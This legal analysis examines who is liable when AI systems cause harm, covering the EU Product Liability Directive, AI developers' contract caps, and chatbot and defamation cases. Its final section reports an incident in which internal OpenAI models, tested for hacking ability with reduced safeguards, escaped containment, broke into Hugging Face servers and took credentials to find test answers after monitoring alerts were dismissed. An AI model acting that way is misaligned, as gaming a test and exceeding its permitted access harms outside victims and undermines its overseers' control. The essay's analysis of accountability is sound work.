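In the hospital example, the patient who received the wrong dose can recover medical costs, lost income and, where national law provides for it, compensation for pain and suffering. Medically recognised psychological harm also counts, which would help people who allege that a chatbot damaged their mental health without injuring them physically. The new law removes two limits in the 1985 law, which excluded the first €500 of property damage and let countries cap a manufacturer's total liability for personal injury.

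The hospital cannot claim compensation under the Directive for its closed ward because it is not a natural person. The recitals also confirm that pure economic loss does not trigger liability. Privacy violations and discrimination do not trigger it either, though other laws may provide a remedy for them.

Compensation covers damage to property unless the owner used it exclusively for work, and it never covers the defective product itself. The rule for data is stricter, since any professional use rules out compensation. If a faulty AI agent ruins a laptop that a freelancer uses for work and for family photographs, she can claim for the laptop, but not for an erased file that she used for both purposes.

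### Proving the claim

The claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This test is close to California's consumer-expectations test, and the claimant does not have to propose a safer design. Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. But releasing a better version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective, which helps developers that replace their models every few months.

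A claimant who has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can obtain a court order for relevant evidence held by the defendant. The court must keep the order proportionate and can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who may attend a hearing. It can also require the defendant to compile material into a new document and present it in an understandable form. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Belgium's government accepts that this goes further than existing Belgian rules. But the right to disclosure exists only once a case is before a court, and the Directive leaves earlier disclosure to national law.

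Several presumptions then make the claimant's task easier. The defendant can rebut all of them.

| What has happened, or what the claimant can show | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose the evidence it was supposed to | A defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage | A defect |
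| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The recitals give a glass bottle that explodes in ordinary use as an example of an obvious malfunction, so a European claimant in Gladys Escola's position would start with a presumption that the bottle was defective.

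The final presumption matters most for AI. According to the recitals, a claimant does not have to explain how an AI system works, or even why its workings make the case hard to prove. The patient might show that the dosing program gave correct doses until the AI changed it and wrong ones afterwards. That could well be enough to show that a defect is likely, and the developer would then have to explain the change.

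Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, written for companies, warns that these presumptions may in practice reverse the burden of proof. The warning overstates the Directive's effect, since the claimant must still show that a defect or a causal link is likely. National versions could go further. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that the Swedish and Finnish drafts drop the word "excessive", so ordinary difficulty might be enough to trigger a presumption. Reed Smith doubts that the Directive allows this, and the courts may have to decide.

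### Defences, and the maker who keeps control

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. But this defence fails if the defect comes from software, an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control. Being able to supply updates is enough to count as control.

Hosted software rarely leaves its maker's control in this sense. If a developer changes its model and the new version corrupts a hospital's dosing code, the developer cannot defend itself by arguing that the model was sound when the hospital subscribed. The maker of installed software is in a similar position while it can send updates. The Directive does not oblige anyone to provide updates, but a manufacturer that does not fix a known security hole is liable for the resulting damage. It is not liable for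 failing to update if it supplies a fix that the owner does not install.

Another defence protects a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a company's own ignorance is no excuse. Where the manufacturer keeps control of the product, the recitals apply the test to the whole period of control, so a developer may lose the defence for a flaw that was undiscoverable in 2027 once researchers learn how to find it. I don't expect developers to succeed often by arguing that nobody can predict a language model's individual errors, since everyone in the industry knows that models make such errors.

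The developer still owes the patient the full amount if the hospital failed to test the repaired code or a hacker exploited a weakness in it, though the developer may be able to recover part of that amount from another company that is also liable. A court can reduce the award only if the injured person, or someone for whom that person is responsible, was at fault.

Article 15 prevents a company from limiting or excluding its liability to an injured person by contract, and national law may not cap that liability either. Terms of service that cap damages at a year's subscription fees therefore have no effect on a claim under the Directive. Businesses can still agree among themselves who bears the cost. For instance, a manufacturer that uses a small software company's component can waive its right to recover from that company what the manufacturer paid a victim.

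An injured person has three years to sue from when they learned, or should have learned, of the damage, the defect and who is liable. The right expires ten years after the product reached the market or entered use, or after 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can also sue its importer or authorised representative in the EU. An American developer that serves European users directly may have neither, leaving the claimant to pursue a company overseas.

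### A system that nobody ever sold

Unlike Section 402A in the United States, the European Union's Directive does not require a seller, because it covers products put into service as well as those placed on the market. Article 4 defines "putting into service" as a product's first use in the Union as part of a commercial activity, if nobody has placed the product on the market beforehand. Its definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who "develops, manufactures or produces a product for their own use".

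Article 11 exempts a manufacturer that proves it "did not place the product on the market or put it into service". A company that uses its own AI system in its business has put the system into service, so this defence should fail. The company might argue that the "or" makes either condition sufficient, and that it is exempt because it never sold the system. But that reading would exempt every manufacturer that makes a product for its own use, and the legislators would have had no reason to mention such manufacturers.

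Strict liability therefore appears to cover in-house AI, and an older case, *Veedfald* (2001), supports this conclusion. A Danish public hospital flushed a donor kidney with a fluid from a sister hospital's pharmacy, and a defect in the fluid made the kidney unusable. The hospitals' owner argued that it had never put the fluid "into circulation", the phrase used in the 1985 law. The Court of Justice held that using the fluid to treat a patient was enough. The ruling may not extend to a stranger harmed by an in-house system, however, because Veedfald was a patient receiving a service.

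The same reasoning could help a client of a finished-work service. The report the client bought is information, but the AI system that wrote it is a product the developer made and put to use. An injured person could try to sue over the system instead of the report, but would then face the dispute over whether bad information can be a software defect.

Under the own-use rule, a business that develops software for itself may be a manufacturer, because its first use of the software may count as putting it into service. A hospital that writes its own dosing program could therefore be a manufacturer. Januschewsky reasons that software used only internally does not make its user a manufacturer. That is right for the guide's example of a tax adviser who drafts letters with ChatGPT, since the adviser did not develop it. But Januschewsky applies similar reasoning to home-made desktop tools, on the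 ground that they never reach the market, and the own-use rule may cover those tools if their maker uses them for business.

There is some doubt about whether the Directive covers in-house use. It does not define commercial activity, and a developer could argue that experiments on an unreleased model are research. Kwon and Casper's distinction would be a sensible place to draw the line, so that a system counts as in use once it performs tasks and generates value. The definition of putting into service also refers to use "in return for payment or free of charge", which sounds more like supplying a customer than using one's own system. The recitals' examples are lifts, machinery and medical devices, none of which is software.

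A more serious limit is that the first use must take place in the Union. If engineers in Dublin log in to an American developer's unreleased model, that is probably use in the Union even if the servers are in Virginia. If nobody in the Union uses the model but it causes an accident there from abroad, the developer has a strong argument that it never put the model into service. Many of the most capable systems belong to American companies, so this limit could exempt much of the in-house use that worries safety researchers.

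National wording may add to the uncertainty. The German government's February bill defined a manufacturer as anyone who develops or makes a product, or has one made, but did not separately mention people who do so for their own use. The bill did include putting into service, so German courts should reach the same result, but a claimant would have to rely on more general wording.

### An injured pedestrian and an online shop

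Suppose a company in Munich develops an AI system to drive delivery carts between two of its buildings. It starts using the system in January 2027 and never sells it. A cart later mounts the pavement and breaks a pedestrian's leg.

The pedestrian has a good claim because she is a natural person with a physical injury, and the company developed the software for its own use and first used it in the Union as part of its business. She does not need a contract with the company or proof that it was careless. A cart that drives onto a pavement is probably an obvious malfunction, in which case the court will presume a defect. The company could still try to show that something else, such as a third party's faulty brake, caused the accident.

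Her claim would be much harder if she did not know the system existed. Suppose an in-house coding agent disrupts a network, a hospital monitor loses its connection, and a patient dies. The Directive covers that death in principle, but the family would have to discover that the agent existed and then show that it was plausibly involved before a court would order disclosure.

Suppose the agent only takes a payment network offline for a day, and an online shop loses €200,000 in sales. The shop has no claim under the Directive because it is a company. A sole trader would have no claim either, because the loss is purely economic. The result would be the same even if the agent had wiped the shop's customer records, because the shop used them for work.

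This exclusion matters more for in-house AI than the pedestrian's successful claim does. A model that works on its developer's code and servers is more likely to cause outages, leaks or corrupted business data than physical injury. The recitals distinguish data leaks from the destruction of data and leave leaks to privacy law. Europe has extended strict liability to in-house systems, but only for a few of the harms they are likely to cause.

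### The law that would have helped with fault claims

The shop would have to sue under national law, usually by proving fault. In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to make such cases easier. It would have covered claims by businesses as well as individuals, for any kind of damage that national law already compensated.

The proposal would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems, even before the victim filed a claim. If a claimant established that a defendant had breached a relevant duty of care, courts could also, in some circumstances, have presumed that the breach led to the AI's harmful output. The claimant would still have had to show that the output caused the damage.

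In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. The Product Liability Directive's disclosure rules and presumptions apply only to claims over defective products, so they do not replace what the proposal would have provided. National rules also differ on which losses can be compensated. Germany's general fault provision protects interests such as health and property but does not cover purely financial loss, so the shop would probably lose there unless it could bring its case under another rule. French law starts from the broader principle that anyone whose fault causes damage must repair it, so the shop would have a better chance there.

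The withdrawn proposal would have left that difference in place, but it would have helped the shop find out what the agent had done, which may be the hardest part of the case when the system is in-house.

### The start date and older systems

As first published, the Directive covered products that reached the market or entered use "after 9 December 2026", and the old law continued only for products from before that date. Neither law would have covered a product launched on 9 December itself. A correction of 7 May 2026 closed this gap by changing the wording to "after 8 December 2026", though the European Parliament's official summary, *Liability for defective products*, gives the original date.

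Systems already on the market or in use by 8 December stay under the 1985 rules, even if they injure someone years later. That leaves claimants to argue over whether software was a product under the old law. The cutoff also protects companies that were already using an AI system internally.

The protection ends when someone substantially modifies the system. Product safety rules determine what counts as substantial. Where they set no threshold, the change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and must create a new hazard, change the nature of an existing one or raise the risk. Under the recitals, this test covers software updates and an AI system's continuous learning, and a substantially modified product counts as new from the moment of the change.

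Jones Day suggests that "any substantial modification or update" after the start date may bring an older product under the new law. A routine security patch should not, because the recitals distinguish it from a substantial modification, but replacing a chatbot's underlying model with a far more capable one probably would. Since developers replace their models often, the old rules should soon matter little for hosted and in-house AI, though they will matter for longer for installed software that nobody updates.

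### Which countries are ready

Four of the 27 member states are known to have passed their national laws. Januschewsky reports that Germany's parliament approved its Act on 8 October 2026 and that the official gazette published it on 27 October. Austria's justice ministry sent a draft to parliament the same month, but the government had not introduced a bill by 4 December. The table uses Reed Smith's survey from about August for the other countries.

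| Latest known position | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law passed | Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft prepared | Austria, Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps, no published draft | Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

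Some of these countries have probably made progress since August. Reed Smith expected Slovakia and the Netherlands to pass their laws in the autumn, and Faegre Drinker found in June that preparatory work was under way in Portugal. Northern Ireland is also due to adopt the rules, and Jones Day expects them to extend to Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.

National laws will differ. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, reports that Finland's draft omits the defence for undiscoverable defects, while most other published texts keep it. A developer could therefore be liable in Finland for an undiscoverable defect that would not make it liable in Germany.

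If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot enforce the Directive directly against a private company. National courts must still interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, and the injured person may be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay. If the Munich company's cart had hit the pedestrian in Vienna, and Austria had not yet implemented the Directive, she would have to start with an Austrian statute from 1988.

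## What service contracts shift, and what they cannot

A hospital that loses a week's income because a hosted model damaged its software has no claim under the EU's Product Liability Directive, and American courts may limit the hospital to claims under its contract. The contract, which the developer usually writes, therefore determines who bears most of a business customer's loss.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI offer businesses

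Under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic provides its services and their outputs "as is" and does not promise that they are accurate or error-free. This kind of clause, called a warranty disclaimer, removes promises that the law might otherwise add to a deal. In its May 2025 business agreement, OpenAI does promise that its services will broadly match their documentation, but not that their output will be accurate. Both companies make customers responsible for checking the output.

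Both companies cap their liability at what the customer paid over the previous 12 months, and exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. Anthropic applies both limits to claims for negligence and strict product liability as well as breach of contract. OpenAI lifts these limits for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. If OpenAI breaks its security or confidentiality commitments, for example by leaking a hospital's records, the customer can also claim indirect losses, but the 12-month cap still applies.

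Suppose a customer pays $240,000 a year and a fault in the model costs it $6 million. If the customer proves that the developer broke the contract, it can recover at most $240,000, or 4% of its loss. If $100,000 of that loss was the cost of repairing its systems and the rest was lost profit, it would recover less than 2%.

The cap also weakens the developer's reason to prevent the fault. If this customer runs a 2% risk of the $6 million loss each year and a $50,000 test would eliminate it, the test prevents $120,000 in expected harm but saves the developer only $4,800 in expected damages. Shavell's restaurant owner with too little money to pay for fire damage has the same reason to leave out sprinklers. The incentive is somewhat stronger when a developer has many customers, because one test of a hosted model protects everyone who uses it. With eleven customers like this one, the developer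 would save more than the test costs.

Developers can reasonably argue for caps on their liability because one bad update can affect every customer on the same day, and the developer may not know whether a customer is drafting newsletters or calculating drug doses. The customer does know, and can check the output or buy insurance. This argument is convincing for a hospital group whose lawyers can negotiate a higher cap, but much less so for a small clinic that accepts the standard terms online.

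### Who pays when an outsider sues

An indemnity covers claims from people outside the contract. Anthropic and OpenAI both promise to defend business customers against claims that the service infringes someone's intellectual property, and their liability caps don't apply to that promise. Neither offers a similar indemnity for physical injury claims.

The intellectual property cover also has gaps. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, customers can lose protection for output if they ignored a relevant safety feature or modified the output. OpenAI offers no indemnity for services still in testing. Anthropic excludes claims that arise from combining its output with other technology, such as when a hospital adds generated code to its own program.

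Customers also give indemnities. OpenAI requires them to cover claims related to the applications they build on its models and to their "Customer Content", which appears to include the model's output. If a patient injured by the hospital's application sued OpenAI, the company could try to recover its costs from the hospital, and the cap would not limit what the hospital owed. Anthropic requires a narrower indemnity, mainly for claims about the customer's own data or about prohibited uses.

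Use restrictions can move a loss from one party to the other, because a customer that breaks one may lose the developer's indemnity and have to indemnify the developer instead. OpenAI states that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. It also makes users responsible for what its AI agents do on their behalf, including purchases. Software that customers download counts as part of the service and comes with the same disclaimers, so having a copy gives a customer little extra contractual protection.

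Both companies send business disputes to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a judge. Anthropic's customers arbitrate in Dublin if they are in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK, and in San Francisco otherwise. Arbitrators' decisions do not bind later courts and often stay confidential, so a fault could harm hundreds of business customers without any public ruling on whether the developer had been careless.

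### What individual users accept

Contracts with individuals cap liability at smaller amounts. A subscriber paying $20 a month could recover up to $240 under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply outside Europe, and up to $120 under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025). Users who pay nothing could recover up to $100 from either company. OpenAI's users outside Europe also give up class actions and agree to arbitration, unless they opt out of arbitration within 30 days of opening an account.

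OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, which also cover Switzerland and the UK, are much more generous to consumers. The company promises reasonable skill and care, sets no fixed cap on its liability to them and lets them sue in their local courts. If they use the service for business, liability is capped and California law applies.

| Contract | Most the developer agrees to pay | Outside claims the user must cover |
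|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, businesses | 12 months' fees | Those over the customer's data or prohibited uses |
| OpenAI, businesses | 12 months' payments | Those over the customer's applications, content or breaches |
| Anthropic, individuals | Six months' payments or $100, whichever is greater | Almost any connected with the user's use |
| OpenAI, individuals outside Europe | 12 months' payments or $100, whichever is greater | None, unless the user is a business |
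| OpenAI, European consumers | No fixed sum | None, unless the user is a business |

The difference between OpenAI's two sets of consumer terms is good evidence that consumer law changes what companies offer, since the service is much the same in both places. Even so, in *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) found much to criticise from an EU consumer's position. They examined the November 2025 terms of six AI services, all of which made users solely responsible for the output. Pandit and colleagues consider this unworkable because the output also depends on the model and on hidden instructions that users cannot see or change.

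They also found that Mistral, the French developer, prohibited customers from reporting a "serious incident" to an authority unless AI law required it. A clause like this can weaken oversight as well as liability.

### Where the law overrides the contract

A contract's liability cap does not bind outsiders. The patient who received the wrong dose, for example, can still sue the developer for negligence or under product liability law. The contract may determine whether the developer can recover any damages it pays from the hospital.

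Some limits on liability are unenforceable even between the parties to a contract. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury. California law governs Anthropic's contracts with business customers outside Europe, so the liability cap in those contracts would not protect Anthropic from a claim for wilful injury, even though the terms make no exception for wilful harm.

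A customer in the United States may gain further protection if hosted software counts as goods. Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted, adds a promise that goods are fit for their ordinary purpose. A written disclaimer of that promise must be conspicuous. A court can also set aside a limited remedy that fails "of its essential purpose", such as a promise to repair something that nobody can repair. In *Advent Systems v. Unisys* (1991), a federal appeals court treated software as goods, but American courts have split over hosted software because the customer gets access to it rather than a copy.

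Developers draft their contracts to hold up whether a court classifies the AI as a good or a service. Anthropic and OpenAI print their disclaimers in capital letters, name the implied warranties they exclude, and apply their liability caps even if a remedy fails of its essential purpose. The classification therefore probably matters less to business customers than the attention it receives suggests. It matters more to someone physically injured by a consumer product, because the Uniform Commercial Code presumes that a limit on damages for such an injury is unconscionable.

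European consumers have stronger rights. Under Directive 93/13, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. The Directive's list of terms that may be unfair includes limits on liability for death or injury and some compulsory arbitration clauses. Directive 2019/770 requires digital services to meet consumers' reasonable expectations, and generally applies whether consumers pay money or provide personal data instead. A supplier may fall short of that standard only if the consumer expressly and separately accepts the specific shortcoming, so a general warning that output may be wrong is probably not enough. The usual remedies are repair, a lower price or ending the contract, while national law governs damages. A consumer injured by a defective product can also rely on the Product Liability Directive, which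 overrides contractual caps on liability.

In the UK, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 has a similar fairness test and stops businesses from excluding liability to consumers for death or injury caused by negligence. The Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 applies the same ban to contracts between businesses and requires many other exclusions in standard terms to be reasonable. But British businesses that accept Anthropic's terms agree to be bound by Irish law, so they might not be able to rely on the 1977 Act.

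### Who answers for what a chatbot tells the public

A company that puts a chatbot on its website is using someone's software to speak to its customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about fares after his grandmother died. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), the chatbot replied that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline had no such policy and refused to pay. It argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, called this "a remarkable submission".

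Rivers found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. The chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy, but he saw no reason a customer should check one part of a website against another. The decision does not bind other courts, though its reasoning is hard to fault. If an airline licensed a chatbot on terms like Anthropic's, it would owe its passengers full damages but could recover no more than a year's fees from the developer.

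In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) proposes a general rule that companies answer for AI agents as they do for human ones. Otherwise, he argues, a business could escape responsibility for its mistakes by replacing its staff with AI. This is a strong argument for holding the deploying company liable, but it doesn't settle whether the developer should be liable too.

Google was both developer and deployer in a case before the regional court in Munich. In January 2026, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam" to a search for a local publisher's name. The AI Overview for that search, the generated summary that Google shows with its results, described the publisher as known for dubious business practices, apparently because the AI had confused it with other firms. None of the linked pages made that connection. Google argued that it was only displaying other people's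 information, and that users know they should check what AI produces.

The judges rejected both arguments on 28 May. In LG München I (2026), they treated the summary as Google's own statement, because its AI had weighed the sources and produced claims that none of them contained. They also worried that people in the publisher's position would otherwise have nobody to sue, since the linked websites had never made the false claims. They ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. The court did not award damages, because the publisher had sought only an interim injunction.

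The judges clearly refused Google the leniency that German law gives to ordinary search engines, which have to act only on obvious violations. They left open whether Google had to check a summary before anyone complained, because the publisher had complained by email and through Google's online form, and Google had still not checked the summary against its sources. The judgment is therefore more cautious than Vetrugno (2026), who concludes in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* that any company placing a generative system between itself and the public "now owns what that system says".

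Google said in June that it would appeal (Tech Times, *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*, 2026). According to Vetrugno, courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm have also accepted that companies can be liable for AI output, though under different laws. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which could settle the matter for Germany.

A court in the US state of Georgia reached a different result in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025). ChatGPT had given a journalist a false summary of a lawsuit, naming the radio host Mark Walters as an accused embezzler. According to the blog post *Microsoft wrote the perfect confession and you'll pay the bill*, the court ruled for OpenAI on three separate grounds. Walters had not shown that the company was at fault, and he admitted he had suffered no damage. The court also found that the journalist could not reasonably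 have taken the text as fact, partly because of the warnings in the chat and in OpenAI's terms.

So a disclaimer that Walters never accepted helped defeat his claim. The contract did not bind him, but defamation depends on what a reader would believe, and the warnings were evidence of that. The Munich summary carried no such warning. Adding one might help Google in a future case, although the judges said an overview would be much less useful if users had to check every link. Warnings should matter less when the harm does not depend on anyone's belief, as when a program miscalculates a dose.

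### When the vendor acts for its customers

In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the software company rather than the employers that used its screening tools. He alleges that those employers rejected him for more than 100 jobs. US employment discrimination laws cover employers' agents as well as employers. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in northern California allowed his case to continue on the theory that employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday, whose software recommended some applicants and rejected others.

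Under this theory, the agent is Workday, not its software, so it doesn't matter that an AI system is not a legal person. In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed the age-discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday had told the court that the tools rejected 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

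*Mobley* shows how a hosting company can owe duties to people who never dealt with it, whatever its contracts with employers provide. But the theory depends on the wording of discrimination statutes, so it would not automatically help someone suing over a wrong dose or a corrupted file. It also applies more readily to a tool that makes a specific decision for its customers than to a general-purpose model, whose developer may not know that anyone is using it to screen applicants.

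### Judging finished work

A client who hires an AI developer to deliver finished work can complain that the developer did it badly without proving anything about the model's design. If the work is medical or legal, the developer might have to meet the standard of a competent doctor or lawyer. The law firm Epstein Becker Green sees this kind of professional standard at stake in Nippon Life's suit against OpenAI.

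The law is less settled for programming. American courts have been reluctant to recognise "computer malpractice" since *Chatlos Systems v. National Cash Register* (1979), so a court would probably ask what a reasonably careful software firm would have done. British law adds a promise of reasonable care and skill to most contracts for services. For a dosing program, reasonable care surely includes testing the repaired code on known cases before delivery, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

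Common practice is relevant evidence but not a complete defence, even if developers can show that nobody in the trade reviews every line of AI-written code any more. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that a working radio would have warned them about. Although few tug owners supplied radios at the time, Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

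A consultancy that uses another company's model to do the work may be in the worst position. It owes its client reasonable care, and may have agreed to a liability cap in the millions to win the contract. It can recover no more than a year's fees from the developer, so it has to absorb the difference or insure against it.

### Insurers withdraw from some of the risk

That insurance is becoming less certain. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard policy wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. They apply to general liability policies, which businesses buy mainly to cover claims by outsiders. The broadest exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation when they arise from generative AI. A narrower one removes cover only for harms such as defamation. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a wider exclusion,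 which applies to almost any use of AI, for policies that protect company directors and professionals.

Suppose the $6 million in the earlier illustration was a court award to an injured patient, not the hospital's own loss. A hospital whose insurance policy had no exclusion could pass the claim to its insurer, up to the policy limit. A hospital with an exclusion would have to pay at least $5.76 million itself, even if the developer paid the full $240,000. If the hospital could not pay, the patient would have more reason to pursue the developer, whose own policy might contain a similar exclusion. A large developer could pay from its own funds, but a start-up might go bankrupt and leave the patient with nothing.

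Customers can demand higher caps and wider indemnities, or buy one of the specialist AI policies that some insurers now sell. Large customers have the best chance of getting either. An insurer that covers AI risk, unlike one that excludes it, has a reason to ask how a business tests its AI before setting the premium. This gives the business an outside check that no regulator has to run.

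## Who answers when an in-house system harms outsiders

An outsider harmed by an in-house system usually has no contract to rely on, unlike a business customer of an AI service. In the United States, the outsider usually has no strict product liability claim either, because nobody sold the system. Some claimants can use the EU's own-use rule, but Americans have to rely on claims that do not depend on a sale. An incident in July 2026 has given courts and public authorities a serious chance to apply those claims to in-house AI.

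### What happened to Hugging Face

While OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform that developers use to share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that the company used only internally and never meant to release. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests. The models were looking for answers to the test, and nobody had told them to attack another company.

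Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement when it disclosed it on 16 July, but did not know who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and linked it to Hugging Face the next day. It announced its involvement on 21 July and published a full technical report on 26 August.

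Hugging Face found that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials but not tampered with public models or datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, citing OpenAI's technical report, adds that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into systems belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company. In a July update, OpenAI (2026) said the models had used four accounts on four other services during the incident. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

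Hugging Face had evidence of an attack for five days before the developer responsible came forward, and until then it did not know whom it could sue. Some American laws now require developers to report certain incidents, but reporting an incident to an agency does not compensate anyone it harmed.

Hugging Face does not appear to have sued OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent". He asked the company for $100 million worth of computing resources to build cyber defences, and for the details of the attack, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. If the companies settle privately, no court will decide what OpenAI owed.

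### Negligence and the warning signs

Negligence is the most natural claim for an outsider. It has not required a contract since *MacPherson*, and it covers how a company runs its own operations as well as what it sells. The claimant would argue that OpenAI was careless in isolating the models, monitoring them or deciding when to stop.

OpenAI had several warnings before the intrusion into Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw an agent reach the internet when it was not supposed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, the company opened a security incident and made repairs. It resumed the tests on 7 July, according to *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* by Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026). The intrusion began within days.

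These warnings can affect whether a court finds a company careless. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a party is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose pausing the tests for a week would cost $1 million and an escape would do $20 million of harm. If staff reasonably put the chance of an escape at 1%, the expected harm is $200,000 and they can defend carrying on. If an alert raises the chance to 10%, the expected harm is $2 million and carrying on looks careless.

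A claimant generally has to show that OpenAI should have foreseen harm of the same general kind, but not that it could have predicted an attack on Hugging Face in particular. OpenAI was testing models' ability to hack, with reduced safeguards, after some models had already reached the internet without permission, so an attack on an outside system seems foreseeable.

Without those warnings, the claim would be much harder to prove. The jury in *Escola* could infer negligence from the explosion itself, but nobody has enough experience with advanced AI agents to draw the same inference from an escape. A claimant would therefore need the developer's internal records. OpenAI voluntarily published much of this evidence, but another developer might not.

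Outsiders may also be unable to recover losses that are purely financial. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court refused to let local businesses recover income they lost when a gas leak drove residents away, because the leak had not injured anyone at the businesses or damaged their property. By the same reasoning, a shop that lost sales because an in-house agent took a payment network offline would probably recover nothing for negligence. Hugging Face could argue that the agents had damaged its servers, but much of its cost was probably staff time spent investigating and replacing credentials.

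### If the agents had been employees

Suppose OpenAI had given the same test to human employees, and they had broken into Hugging Face to copy the answers. OpenAI would probably be liable, even if its managers had been careful, because the employees were trying to complete the work they had been given.

Courts have applied this principle broadly. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken sailor returning to his ship turned some wheels on the wall of a dry dock and flooded it, and the ship slid off its supports. The court held his employer, the US government, liable even though it gained nothing from what he did, because damage done by sailors going to and from their ship was a characteristic risk of the government's activity. Attempts to cheat are at least as characteristic a risk of running a hacking test.

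Vicarious liability is hard to apply to an in-house AI system because it requires a person who has done wrong. The Third Restatement of Agency (2006) treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as legal agents. A company that deliberately uses a program to break into a computer is therefore liable for its own act. If the company did not intend the break-in, the claimant must prove negligence.

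Schneier's proposal that companies answer for AI agents as they do for human ones would remove this difficulty. A court would still have to decide when an agent's conduct counts as wrongful. That is easy for a break-in, because the same act by a person would be unlawful, but harder for a faulty line of code. The court might compare the agent with a competent programmer, but AI systems make some mistakes that no competent programmer would and avoid others that most programmers make. No American court appears to have adopted such a rule for AI.

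### Laws against computer intrusion

The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims of some intrusions sue if they lost at least $5,000 within a year and the intruder accessed the computer intentionally. The Act also rules out civil claims for negligent software design, so a claimant cannot use it to sue OpenAI merely for building or containing its models badly.

California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act is more generous. It covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone else to access it. The computer's owner can recover the reasonable cost of checking whether the intruder altered anything, an expense that negligence law may not cover. But the owner must still prove that the access was knowing, which is hard to do when an AI system acted without instructions.

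The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) has sued OpenAI (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). LASST alleges that the agents themselves "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face without permission, and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or in wilful blindness.

OpenAI published extracts from the models' recorded reasoning that support the allegation about the agents. In one, an agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized". The same note from an employee would be damning, but the California statute applies to persons, and no settled rule lets a court treat what a program wrote as something its owner knew.

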